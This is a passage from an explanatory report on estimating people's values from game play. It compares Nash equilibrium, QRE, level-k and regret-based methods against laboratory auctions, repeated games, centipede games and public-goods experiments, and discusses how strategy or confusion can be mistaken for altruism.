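That figure overstates the case against shallow reasoning. With strict best responses and three actions, a level-1 player must think the opponent's actions are equally likely, and a level-2 player is typically certain of one action. Someone who thought that action was 80% likely would match neither level, although quantal level-k allows such beliefs. The participants also saw their opponents' choices after each of the seven or fifteen rounds, whereas level-k describes how people play before they have learned anything.

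Still, some of the failures were large. In one game, every level above 0 should choose the same action, but that action made up only 8% of choices, while another made up 89%.

QRE did no better at predicting beliefs. In all thirteen games, Goeree and García-Pola rejected the hypothesis that average beliefs matched actual play. In one game, one action made up 88% of choices, but participants on average expected it only 52% of the time. Only 64% of choices were best responses to the participants' stated beliefs.

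Goeree and García-Pola propose an alternative, S equilibrium, that assumes less. People may make mistakes, but they choose the best action more often than any other. Their beliefs about others may be wrong, as long as the same action is best under those beliefs and under the others' true frequencies. 78% of the stated beliefs met this condition. For Ann, S equilibrium gives a lower bound of 3, the same as regular QRE, so it excludes both 1.81 and 2.72.

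### When players don't know what the others want

A level-1 Ann doesn't need to know what Bob wants, but a level-2 Ann does, and a level-3 Ann also needs to know what Bob thinks she wants. So far we have assumed that Ann and Bob know these things, but strangers often don't.

In *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) try to infer both what each player wants and what each thinks the others want. Their "level-2" refers to beliefs about objectives and, unlike the levels in level-k, doesn't limit how many steps anyone reasons. Each player works out a Nash equilibrium of the game they believe they are in and plays their own part of it.

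This model changes what the Nash answer means for Ann and Bob. Suppose each of them plays their part of the mixed equilibrium in the game they imagine. Bob's part is the frequency that would make Ann indifferent if her value were what he thinks it is, so we can infer from his 25% that he believes x is 3. The record would be the same if he were wrong and x were really 5. Ann's 60% depends only on what she thinks Bob wants, so we can't infer x from the record.

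Driving can be more informative, because a driver's path also depends on where they want to go. In Khan and colleagues' main example, two simulated drivers on a two-lane road want to end up in the same lane, but each is wrong about which lane the other wants. They drive too cautiously and block each other. An observer who assumed the drivers knew each other's aims might conclude that both wanted to stay where they were.

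During the deadlock, the new method wrongly inferred that each driver thought the other was heading for the middle of the road. When one car began to change lanes, the method quickly recovered that driver's mistaken belief about the other. It never fully recovered the other driver's belief, because once the cars had separated, that belief no longer affected how either of them drove.

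## Experiments in which the true values were known

Different assumptions gave estimates of 1.41, 3 and 4.62 for Ann's x from the same record. Nothing in the record shows which is right, because only Ann knows what A is worth to her. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides what each outcome is worth, pays the participants accordingly and records their choices. An analyst then estimates the values from the choices alone, and the estimates are compared with the experimenter's numbers to see how far off they are.

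Nisan and Noti illustrate the test with a game from an experiment by Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura, in which people played the same game for 200 rounds. These are the row player's payoffs, with one of them hidden:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | x | 0 |
| Down | 9 | 10 |

In one group, the experimenters had set x to 10. The row players chose Up 11% of the time and the column players chose Left 68% of the time. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, Up and Down must be equally good for the row players, so 0.68x = 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32, and x is about 13.7. QRE with a precision of 1.05 gives about 10.8. Quantal regret, which averages the possible values of x and gives less weight to those that imply more regret, gives about 10.2.

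At that value, Up was worth 6.8 on average and Down 9.32, so the row players' few choices of Up were mistakes. Under the Nash assumption, those choices instead implied that the two actions were equally good.

A single game proves little, so researchers repeat the test many times and summarise the errors, often with the root mean squared error. This is the square root of the average squared error, and it counts large errors more heavily than a plain average does. For example, errors of 1 and 7 have an average of 4 but a root mean squared error of 5.

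The test also assumes that participants care only about what the experimenter pays them. If a participant enjoys winning an auction for its own sake, an estimate above the assigned value may be partly right, but the test counts the whole difference as an error.

### Overbidding and the number of rivals

Bajari and Hortacsu applied the test to an experiment in which 18 MBA students at the University of Houston bid in first-price auctions. Each student's value for an object was between $0 and $30, with every amount equally likely. In each auction, students made one bid for the case of three bidders and another for the case of six, and a coin toss then decided which case applied. Afterwards the experimenters wrote everyone's bids and values on a blackboard.

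In equilibrium, bidders who care only about expected money bid two-thirds of their value when there are three bidders and five-sixths when there are six. The students bid more, about 81% and 87% of their values. If values are evenly spread and bids are a fixed share of them, an analyst who assumes equilibrium multiplies each bid by 3/2 with three bidders and by 6/5 with six. The inferred values are then about 22% too high with three bidders but only about 4% with six. With more bidders, the equilibrium bid is closer to the bidder's value, so overbidding distorts the estimate less.

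The actual estimates followed this pattern. With three bidders, the method inferred many values between $30 and $40, although no student had a value in that range. With six bidders, a statistical test could not distinguish the estimated distribution of values from the true one.

Bajari and Hortacsu also report how far the students bid below their values. With three bidders, they give a true average of 30% and an estimate of 18%, but these figures seem to be swapped. The students' bids rose by about 81 cents for each extra dollar of value, which fits a true average of 18% better than 30%, and inferred values that are too high make the estimated gap between value and bid larger than the true one. With six bidders, the true and estimated figures were close, at 19.0% and 17.6%.

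Bajari and Hortacsu compared this basic model with several others. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true shares of values below each dollar amount.

| Model | Three bidders | Six bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, all bidders alike | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Nash, bidders differ | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| Nash, bidders dislike risk | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Bidders learn from past bids | 13.2 | 5.0 |
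| QRE | 11.8 | 10.5 |

Bajari and Hortacsu ranked QRE last overall, although the learning model did slightly worse with three bidders. QRE does poorly here because low bids hardly ever win. With six bidders, a $10 bid beats all five rivals only about 1% of the time. A student whose object is worth $1 has almost nothing to gain or lose by bidding anywhere from $0 to $10, so the logit rule predicts a nearly random choice among those bids. But no student ever bid more than the object was worth.

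QRE allows a low bid to come from almost any low value, so it cannot distinguish low values from one another. With six bidders, the QRE estimate for the bottom of the range of values was $8.44 instead of $0. With three, the estimate for the top was $38.12 instead of $30.

The model in which bidders dislike risk did best, but only after Bajari and Hortacsu assumed its most important number, the strength of that dislike. They first tried to estimate it for each student from the bids, but in two of the three sessions, most of the estimates implied that students were bidding more than the objects were worth to them. They therefore assumed that a profit of y dollars was worth y^0.5 to everyone, a typical figure from earlier experiments in which the researchers knew the values. This assumption implies bids of 80% of value with three bidders, almost exactly what the students bid. An analyst of real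 auctions would have no such figure to use.

The good fit also doesn't show that the students disliked risk. Setting the exponent to 0.5 halves the inferred gap between value and bid, which corrects for overbidding whatever its cause. When Bajari and Hortacsu used the true values to measure attitudes to risk, most of the same students looked less averse to risk with six bidders than with three, though a stable attitude to risk should not depend on the number of rivals.

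The model in which bidders differ lets each student's values come from a separate distribution. The experimenters actually drew all the values from the same distribution, but the students did bid differently from each other. One bid so aggressively that the inferred values were about 23% too high. Bajari and Hortacsu say they discovered by accident that allowing for such differences improved the estimates. The method needs many bids from each person, and with six bidders it did slightly worse than the basic model.

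In their 2003 working paper, Bajari and Hortacsu cautiously favoured this model because it didn't require them to assume an attitude to risk. In the abstract of the published 2005 version, they instead conclude that the risk-aversion model can produce reasonable estimates. This matters to anyone citing the study in support of ordinary Nash estimates, because the published conclusion depends on an extra assumption about what bidders want.

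A later experiment made it possible to estimate attitudes to risk without borrowing a figure from elsewhere. Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, used auctions among groups of three students at Ohio State University. The students first bid separately. Two of them then formed a team, whose value was the higher of their two values, and bid against the third. The third student's value stayed the same while the competition changed, so comparing that student's two bids gave information about attitudes to risk.

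Assuming that bidders were risk-neutral again made the inferred values too high, and allowing for risk aversion made them considerably more accurate. With the more advanced risk-aversion models, the estimated values did not differ significantly from the true ones in a statistical test. This is encouraging, but the samples were small, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

### Bidders with low values

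The Houston students competed for one object at a time, whereas advertisers compete for several positions on a page. Nisan and Noti (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, had 120 people play the role of advertisers in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one every second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. A click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, a different amount for each member of the group. The worst position attracted a click 2% of the time and the best 38%.

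Half of the groups used a payment rule called VCG, under which bidding one's true value is always best. The simplest estimate of a player's value is then their average bid. Its root mean squared error, as a percentage of the true value, was 23.38%. Choosing the value that gave the player the lowest regret produced almost the same error, 23.37%.

The other half used the generalised second-price rule, which is common in search advertising and gives players a reason to bid below their values. Here the lowest-regret method had an error of 25.5%. A method that treated each player's average bid as a best response to the distribution of rival bids had an error of 28.9%, and one that assumed a particular Nash equilibrium in each auction had an error of 30.6%. Only the difference between the lowest-regret method and the Nash equilibrium method was statistically significant.

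The low-regret assumption worked at least as well as the equilibrium assumption, but none of the methods worked very well. Guessing 33 coins for everyone, without looking at the bids, would have given an error of about 30.7%. That guess requires knowing the average value, but it shows how little the bids from 750 auctions improved the weakest method's estimates (Nisan and Noti discarded the first half of each session as a learning period).

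The largest errors were for players with low values. Under the second-price rule, all three methods overestimated the three lowest values on average. The lowest-regret method estimated the lowest value at 137% of its true level, or about 29 coins instead of 21. Players with the lowest value also earned less than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest value fell less than 6% short.

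Players got their values at random, so the difference was not due to the kind of people who had low ones. Nisan and Noti suggest that it comes from frustration. A player with a low value does best by settling for a poor position, but that feels like losing, so the player keeps bidding for a better one. From these bids, the methods overestimate how much a click is worth to the player, which makes the players' values look more alike than they are.

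An analyst who knew the size of this bias could correct for it. Nisan and Noti significantly reduced the errors by dividing the estimates for players who were usually in the bottom position by 1.37 and making similar corrections for the other positions. However, they calculated these corrections from the true values, so the improvement is an upper bound on what such corrections might achieve.

Quantal regret needs no such information. For players with low values, regret rose slowly as the assumed value moved below the lowest-regret estimate and quickly as it moved above. For players with high values, the pattern was reversed. Averaging over the regret curve therefore tends to lower estimates that are too high and raise those that are too low. In their paper on the method, Nisan and Noti report a root mean squared error of 5.1 coins under the second-price rule, compared with 8.0 for the lowest-regret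 method and between 9.7 and 9.9 for the two equilibrium methods. Guessing a value of 33 for every player would have given an error of 8.5.

### Bids in a live market

Inferring values is harder when people can wait for a better price. In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers post offers and can revise them at any time, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an asking price. A low bid may mean that the buyer has a low value or expects prices to fall.

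Qian and Yu (2026), in *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, used records from more than 9,000 experimental markets of this kind. Their method first trains a neural network to imitate the recorded bids and asking prices, and uses it to simulate new markets. In these simulations, it then trains an artificial buyer, given many different values, to bid as profitably as it can for a given attitude to risk. Finally, for each real buyer, the method finds the value that would have made the artificial buyer most likely to place the same bids.

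Like the auction formula, this method uses observed behaviour in place of the players' unknown beliefs. It assumes that buyers understand how the market tends to move and respond well to it, but the analyst doesn't have to solve for an equilibrium.

The inferred values were off by 22.6 units of currency on average, compared with 56.6 for the best of eight alternatives. This shows that people's behavior can contain useful information about their values even in a complicated market. None of the alternatives assumed Nash equilibrium or QRE, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with methods that do.

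The estimates depended heavily on the assumed attitude to risk. When Qian and Yu assumed that buyers disliked risk, the method systematically underestimated their values. A cautious buyer who values a good at 100 might bid 90 to be sure of getting it. A buyer who values it at 200 but is willing to gamble on a lower price might also bid 90. An analyst who assumed that both were cautious would infer a value of 100 for each.

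Buyers in these markets appeared to seek risk, whereas bidders in the sealed-bid experiments appeared to avoid it. They were different people, so their tastes may have differed. But a buyer in a double auction can start with a low bid and raise it later, which a sealed-bid auction doesn't allow. The estimated attitude to risk may therefore partly reflect features of the market that the model doesn't fully capture.

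### Practised players and first encounters

Selten and Chmura's experiment allows a more direct comparison of Nash equilibrium, QRE and regret. It covered twelve games with two actions per player. Each of the 108 groups had four row players and four column players, who played a randomly chosen opponent in every round. For each group, Noti hid each of the game's eight payoffs in turn and estimated it from the group's average behaviour.

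Three of the methods Noti tested have not appeared earlier in this report. In action sampling, players choose the best response to a small sample of their opponents' past actions. In payoff sampling, they compare small samples of what each of their own actions has earned. In impulse balance, players feel a pull towards the other action whenever it would have earned more, with losses counting double. They settle where the pulls in each direction are equal.

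| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Estimates within 3 of the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| QRE | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

Nash equilibrium clearly did worst. The ranking of the others depends on the kind of error the analyst most wants to avoid. Quantal regret rarely made large errors, while QRE and the sampling methods were more often close to the true value but were occasionally far off. Quantal regret had a lower root mean squared error than QRE and the sampling methods, but the difference was not statistically significant.

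The comparison also favoured QRE and the sampling methods and, to a lesser extent, every other method in the table. QRE's precision of 1.05 and the sample sizes for the two sampling methods were the values that best fitted these same twelve games when the payoffs were known. Quantal regret used a rule of thumb to set its parameter, and choosing the parameter from the other eleven games instead did not change the result.

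Noti also limited the hidden payoff in every method to between 0 and 22, which were exactly the lowest and highest payoffs in the experiment. Averaging over the possible values pulls quantal regret's estimate towards the middle of this range, but that alone does not explain the method's success. When its parameter is near zero, its estimate is the middle of the range regardless of how people behave, and Nisan and Noti found that its errors were then large. Widening the range increased the errors of all the methods, but quantal regret was still the most accurate.

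In half of the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. When Nisan and Noti used this fact and combined the evidence from both players, simply choosing the payoffs with the lowest regret worked better than quantal regret. Averaging over everyone who had played the same game, rather than using one person's behaviour at a time, reduced the root mean squared error for Nash equilibrium from 4.72 to 3.12. Individual mistakes partly cancel out in an average, so a method that works for a population may work much less well for one person.

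*Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* instead reports a test of how people play a game the first time they encounter it. The 185 participants were recruited online, and each played 24 games once. Both players had three actions, and the payoffs were random, between 0 and 100 points.

The researchers hid a value in these games after people had played them. They split each payoff into some quantity of an imaginary good and a payment, so that

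payoff = value × quantity + payment.

For example, with a value of 20, a payoff of 60 could consist of 2 units of the good plus a payment of 20. The analyst saw the quantities and payments and had to infer the value. Participants saw only the total, so they couldn't make mistakes in adding it up, and the researchers could reuse the same choices with different hidden values.

The researchers estimated the value together with behavioural parameters such as precision. They then used estimates from half of the games to predict people's average earnings in the other half. The table gives the errors as percentages of the true figures, for the lowest and highest hidden values. A "rich" level-0 player weighs features such as an action's best and worst payoffs instead of choosing at random.

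| Model | Error in value, true value 5 | Error in value, true value 80 | Error in predicted earnings, true value 5 | Error in predicted earnings, true value 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,041% | 20% | 1,681% | 30% |
| QRE | 14% | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, random level-0 | 193% | 8% | 586% | 11% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, rich level-0 | 6% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| QRE plus rich level-0 players | 8% | 7% | 12% | 8% |
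| Rich level-0 players only | 13% | 12% | 56% | 18% |

When the true value was 5, the Nash estimate was off by about 52, an error of 1,041%. This probably overstates how badly the assumption itself fails. Changing the hidden value only changes the size of a unit of the good. With a value of 5, the quantities run from 0 to about 20 units, and with a value of 80 they run from 0 to about 1.25, so the good is worth between 0 and about 100 points either way. The percentage errors should therefore be similar for every hidden value. The large difference between the errors at 5 and 80 most likely comes from the computer's search for the best-fitting value, perhaps from where it started. The errors at 80 may better reflect how well each assumption works, and Nash equilibrium is still the worst model at that value.

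A rich model of level-0 players improved the estimates whatever the researchers assumed about the other players. Such a model treats level-0 players' choices as evidence about values instead of discarding them as random. Adding these players to the Nash model raised the share of estimates within 10% of the true value from 12% to 69%, and the cognitive hierarchy model with a rich level-0 reached 84%.

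The known payments were also essential because they let the analyst separate value from precision. When the researchers left them out, estimates from the cognitive hierarchy model with a rich level-0 averaged about 54 for a true value of 5.

### Why the rankings conflict

Nash equilibrium was a good assumption for auctions with six bidders but the worst in the other games. QRE did badly in the auctions, moderately well in the repeated games and fairly well in first encounters. Differences in what the participants knew, how much they lost by making mistakes and what the analyst had to estimate help reconcile these results.

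The Houston students saw every bid and value after each auction, so they could learn how likely a given bid was to win. People who played an unfamiliar game once had no such opportunity, so there was little reason to expect their beliefs to be correct. Practice alone isn't enough, though. The players in the ad auctions, who could not see each other's bids, changed their own bids more and more often over the 25 minutes, and only 13% of the second-price auctions were consistent with the equilibrium that one of the methods assumed.

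The cost of mistakes matters because people have little reason to avoid mistakes that lose them little money. Suppose one of three bidders values the object at $24. Bidding $20 instead of the equilibrium bid of $16 reduces her expected profit by only about $1, but an analyst who assumed equilibrium would infer from the $20 bid that her value is $30, which is $6 too high.

QRE allows for mistakes that barely reduce a player's payoff, so it must treat a choice between actions with similar payoffs as weak evidence about the player's values. This matters little in a game with two or three actions whose payoffs clearly differ. But in an auction with dozens of possible bids, most of which would almost certainly lose and so have similar payoffs, the bids may provide too little evidence to estimate low values.

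The tasks also differed in difficulty. In the repeated games, the analyst knew seven of the eight payoffs and had a precision that already suited the games. In the first encounters, the analyst used 4,440 choices to estimate one value that everyone shared and a few behavioural parameters. Bajari and Hortacsu had to infer a distribution of values from the bids. To estimate QRE's precision as well, they had to assume that values were evenly spread and that their distribution was the same with three bidders as with six. QRE performed poorly there, which is evidence against using it with ordinary auction data, but not against QRE as a description of how people choose.

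### Predicting choices and recovering values

Models that predict behaviour about equally well can differ in how accurately they infer people's values, so predictive accuracy alone is not enough reason to trust the values a model implies. Selten and Chmura compared QRE, the two sampling models and impulse balance as predictors of behaviour in their twelve games, and found no significant differences. When Noti later used the same four models to infer payoffs, the sampling models were significantly more accurate than impulse balance.

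Two models can predict Ann's behaviour almost equally well while implying very different values of x. Suppose her precision is 1 and the models disagree by only 3 percentage points about how often she will go to A. If Bob is there 25% of the time, raising x by 1 makes Ann go about 6 points more often, so the disagreement corresponds to a difference of about 0.5 in x. If Bob is there only 5% of the time, raising x by 1 adds only about 1.2 points, so the same disagreement corresponds to a difference of about 2.5.

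A model can also predict well because the researchers gave it the values. Other researchers had found that QRE with risk aversion explained overbidding well when they knew what the objects were worth to the bidders. Without that information, Bajari and Hortacsu found that the same model fitted extremely poorly. The earlier researchers only had to use the data to work out how people chose, while Bajari and Hortacsu also had to use it to work out the values.

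Sometimes estimates fail for purely computational reasons. An earlier description of level-0 players, called linear4, had markedly improved predictions of people's choices. But its predictions jump as the assumed value changes, which makes it hard for a standard search to find the best-fitting value. In the first-encounter study, none of the models that used linear4 produced an estimate within 10% of the true value. A version whose predictions changed smoothly gave much better estimates.

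A model can also recover values well but predict poorly. When the hidden value was 5, a model with only rich level-0 players estimated it about as accurately as QRE did, with errors of 13% and 14%. But it did not capture how people would respond to each other in new games, where its predictions of their earnings were off by 56%, compared with 24% for QRE.

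## When strategy or error is mistaken for altruism and fairness

Analysts often want to know whether people care about each other. This is hard to infer from behaviour, because both strategy and error can look like kindness. Someone who shares a sum of money may be generous, may fear what will happen if they keep it all, or may have misunderstood the rules.

Misattribution means attributing behaviour to players' values when it comes from their beliefs, their errors or the rules of the game, or the reverse. It can happen when the analyst assumes the wrong beliefs, decision rule or game. The overbidders, for example, seemed to enjoy winning because the analyst was wrong about their beliefs. An analyst assumes the wrong game by leaving out something that matters to the players, such as the chance that they will meet again or their ability to punish each other.

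Suppose Carol can give up c dollars so that others gain b dollars in total. Her altruism weight α is how much she values a dollar for them compared with a dollar for herself. She may also expect her generosity to bring her f dollars later. Under the logit rule,

ln(P(give)/P(keep)) = λ(αb − c + f), and therefore

α = [c − f + (1/λ) ln(P(give)/P(keep))] / b.

Suppose giving costs Carol 60 cents and brings the others $1.20, and she gives 40% of the time. An analyst who assumes a precision λ of 1.35 and no later reward infers that α is 0.25. But Carol could be completely selfish. She might wrongly believe that giving costs her only 30 cents, or expect to get 30 cents back later. She might also choose less carefully, with a precision of 0.68. Any one of these, if the analyst overlooks it, is enough to produce all of her apparent altruism.

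### Offers that nobody can refuse

In Manski's example of the ultimatum game, a selfish proposer might offer half, as a fair-minded one would, because the responder could reject a lower offer. Experimenters can remove this risk by taking away the responder's right to refuse. In this version, called the dictator game, a selfish person gives nothing.

Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared the ultimatum and dictator games. When they paid participants real money, the outcomes differed significantly, with dictators giving considerably less on average than proposers offered. Doubling the amount at stake did not change the results. They concluded that fairness by itself cannot explain the offers in the ultimatum game. But fear of rejection can't explain everything either, because more than half of the dictators gave something.

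It is tempting to measure the two motives by subtraction. If people offer $5 out of $10 in the ultimatum game and give $2 as dictators, then $3 of the offer would be fear and $2 generosity. But the motives need not add up like this. Suppose a proposer values a split at

(own money)^0.8 × (other's money)^0.2,

which would lead a dictator to give $2. Suppose also that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of $5. This proposer offers $5, but so does one who cares only about their own money. Taking away the proposer's generosity would leave the offer unchanged, while taking away the threat of rejection would reduce it to $2. The gift in the dictator game is therefore better evidence of generosity than any part of the ultimatum offer.

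Even in the dictator game, giving may not reflect generosity alone. A dictator might give to look good to the experimenter, for example, which would again mean that the analyst's model of the game was incomplete.

### Passing in the centipede game

In the centipede game, two players take turns to decide whether to take the larger share of a growing sum of money or pass. The game ends as soon as someone takes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran versions with four and six turns. These are the payoffs in the longer one, in cents:

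| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes on turn 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Player 2 takes on turn 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Player 1 takes on turn 3 | 160 | 40 |
| Player 2 takes on turn 4 | 80 | 320 |
| Player 1 takes on turn 5 | 640 | 160 |
| Player 2 takes on turn 6 | 320 | 1,280 |
| Nobody takes | 2,560 | 640 |

On turn 6, a selfish player 2 takes, because taking earns 1,280 and passing earns 640. A selfish player 1 who foresees this takes on turn 5, and the same reasoning, repeated back through the earlier turns, implies that player 1 takes on turn 1. Yet only 37 of McKelvey and Palfrey's 662 games ended on the first turn, as Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola (2016) recount in *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games*.

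An analyst who assumes that player 1 expects player 2 to take on the next turn will read passing as altruism. By passing on turn 1, player 1 would then give up 20 cents and give player 2 another 70, so player 1's altruism weight would have to be at least 2/7. This minimum is the same on every turn.

But a selfish player who is less sure of what the other will do may also pass. Compared with taking now, passing halves her payoff if the other player takes next, but lets her take four times as much on her next turn if the other player passes too. On any turn before the last two, she should pass if she thinks the other player has more than a 1/7 chance of passing. The analyst cannot tell from one pass whether she has an altruism weight of 2/7 or is selfish and modestly optimistic.

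McKelvey and Palfrey's own explanation combines altruism with strategy. If a few people are altruists who always pass, a selfish person can earn more by passing too. Caltech's magazine Engineering & Science (1994) explained that a selfish player who thinks the opponent may be an altruist has an interest in pretending to be one.

McKelvey and Palfrey estimated that about 5% of their participants were altruists, and even that few can lead selfish players to pass in the six-turn game. Suppose everyone knows that 5% of players always pass, and that the rest are selfish and make no mistakes. In equilibrium, everyone passes on the first three turns, and selfish players pass 32% of the time on turn 4. Since the altruists always pass, one in seven of the player 2s who pass on turn 4 is an altruist, which is just enough to make it worthwhile for a selfish player 1 to pass sometimes on turn 5. An analyst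 who took every pass on turn 1 as a sign of altruism would conclude that every player 1 was an altruist, when 95% of them were selfish.

Actual play was less regular, and McKelvey and Palfrey had to add errors in both actions and beliefs to fit it. Later researchers asked whether errors or shallow reasoning could explain passing without altruists. Iriberri and colleagues describe a version of the game by Fey and others in which the total amount of money stays the same. Passing then gives the other player only what the passer loses, so an altruist would pass only if they valued the other's money at least as much as their own. Even so, fewer than half of the pairs at first played as equilibrium predicts. Fey and colleagues found no sign of people who always passed, and QRE explained the behaviour well.

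Level-k reasoning can make a selfish person look even more altruistic. Suppose player 1 is a level-1 reasoner who thinks player 2 is equally likely to plan to take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never. Her expected payoff is 40 cents if she takes at once, 125 if she plans to take on turn 3, 345 if she plans to take on turn 5, and 745 if she always passes. So she always passes, although she cares only about her own money.

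People also seem to adjust their play to whom they expect to face. In a centipede game experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, chess players took earlier against other chess players than against students. It seems likelier that they expected other chess players to take early than that they liked students more. Skill at chess doesn't always lead to early taking, though. Levitt and others later found that chess players who followed equilibrium in other games failed to do so in the centipede game.

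### Sorting people into types

To separate these explanations, Iriberri and colleagues designed 16 centipede games that differed in whether the total amount of money grew, shrank, stayed constant or went up and down. They asked 151 people to play all of them without learning what anyone else had done. They then estimated what share of the participants each model described best, allowing for errors.

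In their main estimates, level-k described 63% of people, QRE 27% and the selfish equilibrium 8%. Another 3% were optimists who acted as if the other player would do whatever was best for them. Hardly anyone tried to maximise the sum of the two payoffs or minimise the difference between them. Iriberri and colleagues concluded that social preferences play a negligible role in explaining departures from equilibrium in these games.

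This conclusion is too strong as a claim about people's values. When the researchers allowed for weaker social preferences, they classified 14% of the participants as altruistic or averse to inequality, and nobody as a selfish equilibrium player. The altruists put a weight of about 0.22 on the other player's payoff, which means they would give up 20 cents so that a stranger could have a dollar. Iriberri and colleagues regard these people as almost selfish because the model of altruism made the same prediction as the selfish equilibrium in 26 of 32 decisions. But someone who would make that sacrifice is not almost selfish, and the predictions overlapped because the games were poor at detecting altruism of this strength.

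Their level-k and QRE types were also selfish by definition, so a kind person who reasoned only one step ahead would probably have been classified as a selfish level-1 player. In another experiment, Healy measured how people valued the outcomes and what they expected of each other, and did find support for social preferences. Iriberri and colleagues object that total payoffs in Healy's games always grew, which seems to exaggerate the role of altruism.

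### Cooperation as a way to build a reputation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a selfish player always defects. Cooperating with someone who cooperates costs $2 and gives them $3, so it requires an altruism weight of at least 2/3.

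Now suppose they play ten rounds, and some people are conditional cooperators who cooperate until their partner defects and then defect for good. A selfish player thinks her partner is a conditional cooperator with probability p and otherwise always defects. If she always defects, she earns $14 from a conditional cooperator and $10 from a defector. If instead she starts by cooperating, carries on until the last round with a partner who does the same, and defects in the last round, she earns $32 from a conditional cooperator and $9 from a defector. Cooperating is better if

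32p + 9(1 − p) > 14p + 10(1 − p),

which holds whenever p is above 1/19, or about 5%. An analyst who treated the ten rounds as ten separate games would see her cooperate nine times and infer a weight of at least 2/3, although her true weight is zero.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues showed in 1982 that rational, selfish players may cooperate until near the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma if there is a small chance their partner isn't simply selfish. Andreoni and Miller tested this idea in 1993. Participants who played ten rounds with the same partner cooperated more than those who changed partners after every round, as one would expect if people care about their reputations.

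However, Cooper and colleagues (1996) found that people also cooperated in games they played only once with each partner, where they had no reputation to build. Altruism can explain this cooperation, but neither altruism nor reputation was enough to explain all the behaviour in the experiments.

The last round of a repeated game can help separate altruism from strategic cooperation. A selfish person has no reputation left to protect and should defect, while someone with an altruism weight above 2/3 should keep cooperating with a cooperative partner. This test works only if players know which round is the last, and it can't distinguish altruism from a mistake.

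### Kindness and confusion in public-goods games

Many claims about human altruism rest on public-goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot. In a typical version, four people each start with 20 units. The experimenter multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 units to each person. The contributor loses 0.6 units on balance, so a selfish person who understands the rules contributes nothing. The other three gain 1.2 units between them, which makes the ratio of loss to gain the same as in Carol's choice.

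People contribute about half of their money at first and less as the game goes on. One explanation is that they want to cooperate but become discouraged when others contribute less than they do. Kurzban and colleagues (2001) credit Andreoni with describing the decline as "frustrated attempts at kindness". The alternative is that people start out confused about how to make money and gradually learn that contributing doesn't pay.

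In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) tried to measure kindness and confusion separately. In one version of the game, participants' pay depended only on how their earnings ranked against the others'. Contributing could not increase the group's total pay in this version, so Andreoni could attribute contributions to confusion. He estimated that about 75% of people cooperated in the ordinary game, about half of them out of confusion and half out of kindness.

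Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, found more confusion. They had 616 people in Switzerland first play one round with three computers that chose at random. The instructions explained that no other participant would gain or lose by their decision, but 82% still contributed, and the average contribution was 41% of their money.

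The participants then played nine rounds in groups of four. After each round, some groups saw only their earnings, others saw only what their group had contributed, and others saw both. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% in the groups that saw only earnings and from 47% to 29% in those that saw only contributions. People who understood the rules could have worked out their earnings from the contributions, so they would have learned nothing new from seeing their earnings as well. But seeing earnings made contributions fall by an extra 1.5 percentage points per round.

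Finally, everyone played another round with computers. The average contribution was now between 27% and 35%, depending on what people had seen during the game. Learning explains why participants gave less to computers, while disappointment with other people does not. Burton-Chellew and Guérin also mention that contributions declined in much the same way in experiments where people put money into a "black box" without knowing they were in a group.

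Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, looked for the same pattern in 237 published games. The decline in cooperation should depend on features such as group size and the return on contributions if people learn from their own earnings, but on who is in the group if they are reacting to unfairness. The declines fitted the learning explanation better.

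These results are good evidence that confusion matters, but weaker evidence that people ignore each other. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible because contributions did not fall significantly faster in groups that saw them than in groups that saw nothing. But the estimated difference was 0.9 percentage points per round, and the confidence interval extended to 2.2. Only 21 groups saw nothing, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

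Not everyone said they were selfish. When the researchers asked about motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible and 6% to make more than others, but 28% said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes and 12% to help the group even at their own expense.

### How to tell whether people understand

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. Participants had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before they could start. By the researchers' measure, only 2.5% to 4% then misunderstood the game. They argued that people contribute to groups of humans because of social preferences, and that contributions to computers may reflect social norms.

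The main dispute is about what counts as understanding. Wang and colleagues asked how much someone should contribute to maximise their own benefit when the rest of the group contributes 30 units. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in the second experiment still failed a different question. It asked whether the best contribution for someone who wants to maximise their earnings depends on what the others contribute. (It doesn't, because each unit loses the contributor 0.6 whatever the others do.)

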